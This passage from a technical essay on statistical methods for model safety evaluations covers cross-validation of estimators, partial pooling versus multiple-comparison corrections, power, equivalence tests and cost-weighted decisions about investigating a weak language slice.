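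Such comparisons reward good fit and penalize flexibility. Akaike's information criterion, a simple non-Bayesian example, in effect subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each free parameter. In the eight-language example, separate rates fit better than a single rate by 6.1 units but need seven more parameters, so complete pooling scores 0.9 higher. A model with one rate for the first seven languages and another for the eighth fits as well as separate rates with only one more parameter than complete pooling, so it scores 5.1 higher than complete pooling.

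That model has an unfair advantage because we chose the odd language after seeing the results. Correcting for the eight possible choices reduces its lead by about ln 8, or 2.1 units, but it remains well ahead. A developer who compared only complete pooling with complete separation would have kept the eighth language in the pool.

Information criteria also need a probability model of the data, so they can't score a direct estimate. Kawano and colleagues developed a version of design-based cross-validation that can compare direct and smoothed estimates:

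1. Split each slice's labelled items at random into five parts.
2. Compute every candidate estimate from four of the parts.
3. Compare it with the direct estimate from the remaining part.
4. Repeat this for each part and average the squared differences.
5. Subtract the error that comes from the noise in the direct estimates.

The correction in the last step is large because a direct estimate from a fifth of the labels has about √5 ≈ 2.2 times the standard error of one from all the labels. Without it, even a perfect candidate would appear to have a substantial error. A further correction accounts for all five parts coming from the same sample. If the sample differs from the population by chance, the held-out part tends to differ in the same direction, which favours candidates that follow the sample closely.

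### The test on PRISM

Kawano and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings from their September 2026 study, again with 63 domains and about 108 sampled ratings in each. They compared seven estimators. Some used the language model's predicted ratings ("judge" below), and some also used features of the responses ("content"). The grouped versions shared extra information among conversation types for the same model.

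The table shows the scores from one sample and the true typical error over 100 samples, both in points on the 1–100 rating scale.

| Estimator | Score from one sample | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, judge and content | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Grouped smoothing, judge and content | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Grouped smoothing, judge | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Direct, corrected with judge and content | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Smoothed, judge | 2.43 | 2.25 |
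| Direct, corrected with judge | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| Direct | 2.90 | 2.51 |

The scores ranked all seven estimators correctly, but the winner's score was almost 30% below its actual error. Grouping helped when the smoother had only the judge but hurt when it also had content features, which would have been hard to predict.

The ranking was also good over 100 samples. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.89, or about one wrongly ordered pair out of 21. The chosen estimator had an average error of 1.54, close to the best possible 1.53. Splitting the same number of labels into two independent halves, one for fitting and one for checking, gave a rank correlation of 0.78.

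Uncorrected cross-validation chose equally good estimators, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but its score was four times the chosen estimator's true error. The corrected score was only 7% too high on average, so the correction mainly helps a developer judge whether the estimates are good enough to publish.

The method also assumes that the labelled items are a random sample. When Kawano and colleagues sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, the estimates were too low, and collecting more labels didn't help. Cross-validation can't detect this bias, because the held-out ratings share it. A developer who grades only conversations that users have complained about would have this problem.

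### Why an average score can miss one bad estimate

Because Kawano and colleagues weighted the PRISM scores by traffic, the smallest domain counted for only 0.6% of the total. Even with equal weights, an estimator that fails on one slice can still have the best average.

Suppose a developer tests 100 languages with 20 prompts each. The true rate is 90% in 99 of them and 60% in the remaining one. The developer compares direct estimates with estimates partially pooled towards 90% under an assumed spread of 4 points.

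| | Direct estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in each of the 99 languages | 6.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Typical error in the unusual language | 11 points | 26.5 points |
| Typical error over all 100 | 6.8 points | 3.2 points |

Someone choosing by a perfectly accurate average score would pick partial pooling because it halves the overall error, even though it more than doubles the error in the unusual language. The gains in as few as 14 ordinary languages of this size outweigh the loss in the unusual one.

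Looking at each language's score separately doesn't solve the problem when slices are small. Five-fold cross-validation on 20 prompts leaves four in each held-out part, and at a true rate of 60%, a direct estimate from those four has a standard error of 24 points. The developer can instead take a language with hundreds of prompts and a known weakness, repeatedly draw 20 of its prompts, and run each method on those samples along with the other languages' results. This shows how often each method would hide the weakness.

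## Choosing when a missed gap costs more than a false alarm

Resampling can show how often a method would hide a known weakness, but the developer still has to decide what rate is acceptable. That depends on how the harm from hiding a real gap by pooling (a missed gap) compares with the harm from reporting a gap that is only noise (a false alarm).

A missed gap mostly harms people who use the model in the affected language, along with anyone hurt by the unsafe answers. The developer loses most from a false alarm, because it pays speakers of the language to check the prompts and may delay a release. Users can also lose if the developer withdraws a language in which the model was safe.

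The developer usually also picks the statistical method, which creates a conflict of interest. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, advise asking who gains and who loses from each recommended method. They argue that many standard procedures favour certain parties, and that we can see this only by working out the losses those procedures assume.

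### The case for pooling

False alarms accumulate as an evaluator compares more slices. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Suppose a developer tests 20 languages with 20 prompts each and flags any language with 15 or fewer safe responses. If the true rate of safe responses is 90% in every language, each language has a 4.3% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 59%. The false alarms would also look serious, because languages flagged by chance would score about 73% on average, around 17 points below their true rate.

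A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 languages, it lowers the cutoff to 13 safe responses and the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But the test would then flag a language with a true rate of 80% only 9% of the time, down from 37%. A milder remedy limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Uppadhyay and colleagues used it when they compared scores between their five tiers of language resources, and all ten differences remained significant. So a test can still detect a large, well-measured gap after correction.

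Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling makes multiple-comparisons corrections unnecessary. They rarely believe that two true values are exactly equal, so they worry less about reporting a difference where none exists than about getting the sign of a difference wrong or greatly exaggerating its size. A Bonferroni correction leaves noisy estimates unchanged and widens their intervals, while partial pooling moves the estimates closer together.

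Partial pooling reduces false alarms by shrinking the difference between slices, measured in standard errors. When two slices have the same sampling variance, it multiplies this difference by √w, so with w = 0.12, a difference of three standard errors shrinks to about one. The reduction is largest when slices differ little, which is also when a significant difference is most likely to be noise.

Gelman and colleagues tested this in a simulation modelled on the eight SAT coaching experiments. True effects varied by 5 points between schools, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18 points. In each of 1,000 simulated studies, they compared all 28 pairs of schools.

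| | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the correct sign | 63% | 89% |

Partial pooling removed almost all the wrong claims, but also about nine-tenths of the correct ones, which fell from 4.4% of comparisons to 0.4%. When true effects varied by 10 points, correct claims fell from about 10% of comparisons to 3%. Many of the lost differences were small, so missing them may not matter much for SAT coaching, but in a safety evaluation some of them could be the gaps the developer most needs to find.

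Pooling isn't always the more cautious method. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores between US states, where the true differences are large, partial pooling gave more confident claims than the standard correction. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) also supports their argument, with simulations in which a hierarchical model kept the chance of any false positive below 2.5% without a correction, and that chance fell as the number of comparisons grew.

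### What pooling leaves unsettled

Gelman made the argument more strongly in a blog post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), using a simulation of a million comparisons. When the spread of true effects was half the size of the noise, 7.4% of ordinary intervals excluded zero, and 14% of those had the wrong sign. Only 62 of the million Bayesian intervals excluded zero, and about 3% of those had the wrong sign.

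The post assumes that the analyst's distribution of true effects is correct. An evaluator who assumes a spread of 4 points when one language lies 30 points below the rest has the wrong distribution. Gelman and colleagues also say that the model should include anything known beforehand about which effects are expected to be larger. They wouldn't treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as exchangeable, and the same caution applies to combinations of language, policy area and type of attack.

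*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) acknowledges that researchers who use shrinkage can't determine the exact false-positive rate before an experiment, although they can estimate it by simulation. The paper still favours shrinkage, on the grounds that an approximate rate that researchers actually achieve is better than an exact one that doesn't apply to their data.

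Pooling also can't remove an error that all slices share. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes this point about averaging estimates from different study designs, since close agreement between the estimates doesn't show that their biases cancel. Similarly, if a lenient grader adds 5 points to every language's score, the scores may agree closely, and pooling will pull them towards a mean that is 5 points too high.

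Greenland and Hofman strongly favour hierarchical models, which include partial pooling. They discuss a study of grandparents' food supply and deaths from cardiovascular disease, which reported eight subgroup results and emphasized one with a p-value of 0.04. Fitting a single effect to all the data gives a hazard ratio of about 0.95, with limits of 0.73 and 1.23. Shrinking the eight results towards that estimate would have removed the significant finding.

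But they also say that hierarchical models don't determine how much harm each of the two errors does. We can use a pooled estimate to summarize the evidence without weighing those harms, but any decision depends on them. In their view, the Bonferroni correction makes sense only if, for everyone with a stake in the result, real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than false negatives. Safety testing in a language with little training text is close to the opposite case.

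### Why a non-significant difference doesn't justify pooling

An evaluator might test whether a slice differs from the others and pool it if the difference isn't significant. With 20 prompts, the outcome depends largely on the sample size. The cutoff of 15 safe responses keeps the false-alarm rate at 4.3%, but it detects a slice with a true rate of 80% only 37% of the time, so the developer would pool the slice despite a 10-point gap in nearly two out of three cases. A slice with 16 safe responses would pass, even though its Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%.

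The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power. To compare two slices with true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, an evaluator needs about this many items in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For rates of 90% and 80%, n is 196, or about 200 prompts per slice. For 90% and 85%, n is nearly 700. A developer who already knows the other languages' rate accurately needs fewer prompts, because only the new slice adds noise. About 90 would be enough to tell a true 80% from a known 90%.

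Herlihy and colleagues found no significant difference between demographic groups in their hospital model's false negative rate (p = 0.47). But the intervals were so wide that they considered the samples too small to determine whether the model performed equally well for every group.

### Testing for equivalence

An evaluator can use an equivalence test to get positive evidence that two slices are similar. The evaluator assumes that the slices differ by at least some margin, then checks whether the data rule that out. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original.

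The evaluator chooses the smallest difference between the slices that would matter, say 5 points. One test checks whether the true difference is above −5 points, and another checks whether it is below 5 points. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can treat the slices as equivalent. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −5 and 5 points.

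In the eight-language example, each of the first seven languages has 180 safe responses out of 200. The difference between any two of them is zero, with a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 90% interval runs from −4.9 to 4.9 points and the pair just passes. One more unsafe response in either language would make the pair fail. A language with 18 safe responses out of 20 also scores 90%, but the interval for its difference from one of the seven extends about 12 points either way.

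Establishing equivalence therefore takes a lot of data. If both slices have a true rate of 90%, the evaluator needs about 620 prompts per slice for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a 5-point margin, or about 155 with a 10-point margin.

A developer may need to show only that a small slice isn't much worse than the others, but even that is hard with 20 prompts. Showing at the 5% level that the true rate of safe responses is above 80% requires all 20 responses to be safe, and a model with a true rate of 90% would achieve that only 12% of the time. Passing also shows only that the slices' averages are close, so it doesn't justify borrowing item difficulties from the other slices.

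An evaluator can also require a minimum gap before raising an alarm. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 subgroups chosen in advance. In nine subgroups, the difference in accuracy between the models was distinguishable from a preset minimum. Only one of these, patients with cardiac diagnoses, also had enough data for adequate statistical power.

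Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest estimated vulnerability, a measure that combines disagreement between the models with the death rate. But that subgroup had too little data to meet the full rule for high priority. A developer who finds a language with a high estimated risk but too little data should collect more before treating it as safe.

### Working the decision

Suppose a developer considers a gap serious if a language's true safe rate is below 80%, and thinks that missing one costs 20 times as much as investigating a language that turns out to be fine. Let p be the probability that the true rate is below 80%. If one false alarm is the unit of cost, leaving the language alone has an expected cost of 20p, and investigating it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Investigating is cheaper when

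20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 = 4.8%

This calculation counts only mistakes, so it assigns no loss to an investigation that finds a real gap. The developer can use the same threshold for every language, however many are tested, without a further correction for multiple comparisons, as long as the probabilities are right and the losses from individual mistakes add up.

For the eighth language, with 12 safe responses out of 20, ordinary partial pooling gave an estimate of 86.5% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The 80% mark is 1.72 standard deviations below that estimate, so p is about 4.3% and the developer would not investigate. Under the mixture model, which allows for the language being unlike the others, p is about 89% and the developer would investigate. The data and costs are the same in both cases, so the decisions differ only because of the pooling assumption.

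The decision to leave the language alone is also a close one, with an expected cost of 0.85 compared with 0.96 for investigating. Small changes to the assumptions reverse it:

| Assumption about the eighth language | Probability of a true rate below 80% | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Common mean 90%, σ = 3 points | 0.3% | No |
| Common mean 90%, σ = 4 points | 4.3% | No |
| Common mean 90%, σ = 5 points | 14% | Yes |
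| Common mean 90%, σ = 10 points | 69% | Yes |
| Common mean 90%, σ = 4 points, beta distribution instead of a bell curve | 31% | Yes |
| Prediction of 75% from language features, σ = 5 points | 95% | Yes |
| Mixture model | 89% | Yes |

The developer could leave the language alone only if confident that true rates vary by no more than about 4 points and that the bell curve is a good enough approximation with 20 prompts.

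We can also convert each rule into a cutoff and calculate how often it would lead to an investigation at different true rates.

| Rule for 20 prompts | Investigate at | True rate 90% | True rate 80% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test at the 5% level | 15 safe or fewer | 4.3% | 37% | 95% |
| Bonferroni correction for 20 languages | 13 safe or fewer | 0.2% | 9% | 75% |
| Partial pooling with σ = 4 points, costs 20 to 1 | 11 safe or fewer | below 0.1% | 1% | 40% |
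| Mixture model, costs 20 to 1 | 17 safe or fewer | 32% | 79% | above 99% |

With partial pooling, the developer would miss a 30-point gap more than half the time, even though the rule treats a missed gap as 20 times worse than a false alarm. With the mixture, the developer would investigate about a third of the languages that have no gap. That is far above the usual 5%, but it is reasonable if 20 to 1 is the right weighting.

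*Error costs when testing at multiple alpha levels* (2024) cites Miller and Ulrich's finding that very strict significance levels are best when real effects are rare and false positives are relatively harmful, and that looser levels are best in the opposite case. The paper recommends reporting results at several levels, because researchers seldom know precisely how harmful each kind of error is. A developer can likewise check several thresholds, such as 17% if a missed gap is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and 2% if it is 50 times as bad. The developer would investigate the eighth language at either threshold with the mixture, but only at the 2% threshold with partial pooling and σ = 4 points.

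Investigating a language and withdrawing it also need different thresholds. If wrongly withdrawing a language is half as bad as missing a gap, the developer should withdraw it only when p is above one-third. With 16 safe responses out of 20, p is 16% under the mixture, which is high enough to investigate the language but not to withdraw it.

### An order for the questions

A mistake about what a slice measures can't be corrected by a better estimate of σ, so the order of the questions matters:

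1. **Same capability.** Check whether the models that do best in other slices also do best in this one. If the model can't read the script, for example, estimate the slice separately.
2. **Comparable items.** Ask a speaker of the language to read the prompts and check the grading, and give the same prompts to other models. Correct faulty items before pooling anything.
3. **Known features.** Replace the overall mean with a prediction if earlier evaluations show which slices tend to score lower. For the eighth language, changing the centre from 90% to 75% raises p from 14% to 95% when σ is 5 points.
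4. **Remaining departures.** Estimate how far slices may still lie from their predictions, and use a model that allows a few of them to stand apart.
5. **Cost of error.** Decide how large a gap matters, what each mistake would cost and who would bear it.
6. **Further sampling.** Collect more items if reasonable assumptions lead to different actions.

Herlihy and colleagues used a similar order to look for differences between patient groups. They first accounted for clinical history, then tested whether adding race, age and sex improved the fit. It did for accuracy (p = 0.005), so differences in clinical history didn't fully explain the accuracy gap.

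A developer who collects more prompts should at first score them separately from the original ones. The developer noticed the eighth language because its score was low, and slices picked for low scores tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has changed. With 90 new prompts, the standard error would be about 5 points at a true rate of 60% and 3 points at 90%, so the new score would clearly distinguish between those two rates. The developer should fix the number of new prompts in advance, because testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms more likely.

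### What to publish

For each slice, a developer should publish the item count, the direct estimate, the pooled estimate and w. In the eight-language example, with partial pooling at σ = 4 points, the entries would look like this:

| | Each of the first seven languages | Eighth language |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 20 |
| Direct estimate, with 95% Wilson interval | 90% (85% to 93%) | 60% (39% to 78%) |
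| Pooled estimate, with 95% interval | 90% (86% to 94%) | 86.5% (79% to 94%) |
| w | 0.78 | 0.12 |

If the developer uses a mixture, the table should also include the probability that each language stands apart.

The developer should commit to a written pooling rule before seeing the results. The rule should state the common mean or the features that replace it, how the developer will set σ, and which results will lead to an investigation. Otherwise, a developer who would rather not investigate the eighth language could choose σ = 3 points after seeing its score and report a 0.3% chance of a serious gap.

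Adu Bonsu's study shows why this helps readers. It set in advance how far a model's overall accuracy could fall below the best model's, and one of the two main models fell further than that. The paper reports this and makes a weaker claim as a result. But it doesn't justify several of its other fixed values, including the minimum gap, and says the analysis plan should document the reasons. A developer should publish the reasons for σ and the cost ratio too.

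Readers also need to know how the developer selected the items. Kawano and colleagues note that evaluators often score models on a subset of a benchmark chosen using other models' results. They recommend random sampling with known selection probabilities instead.
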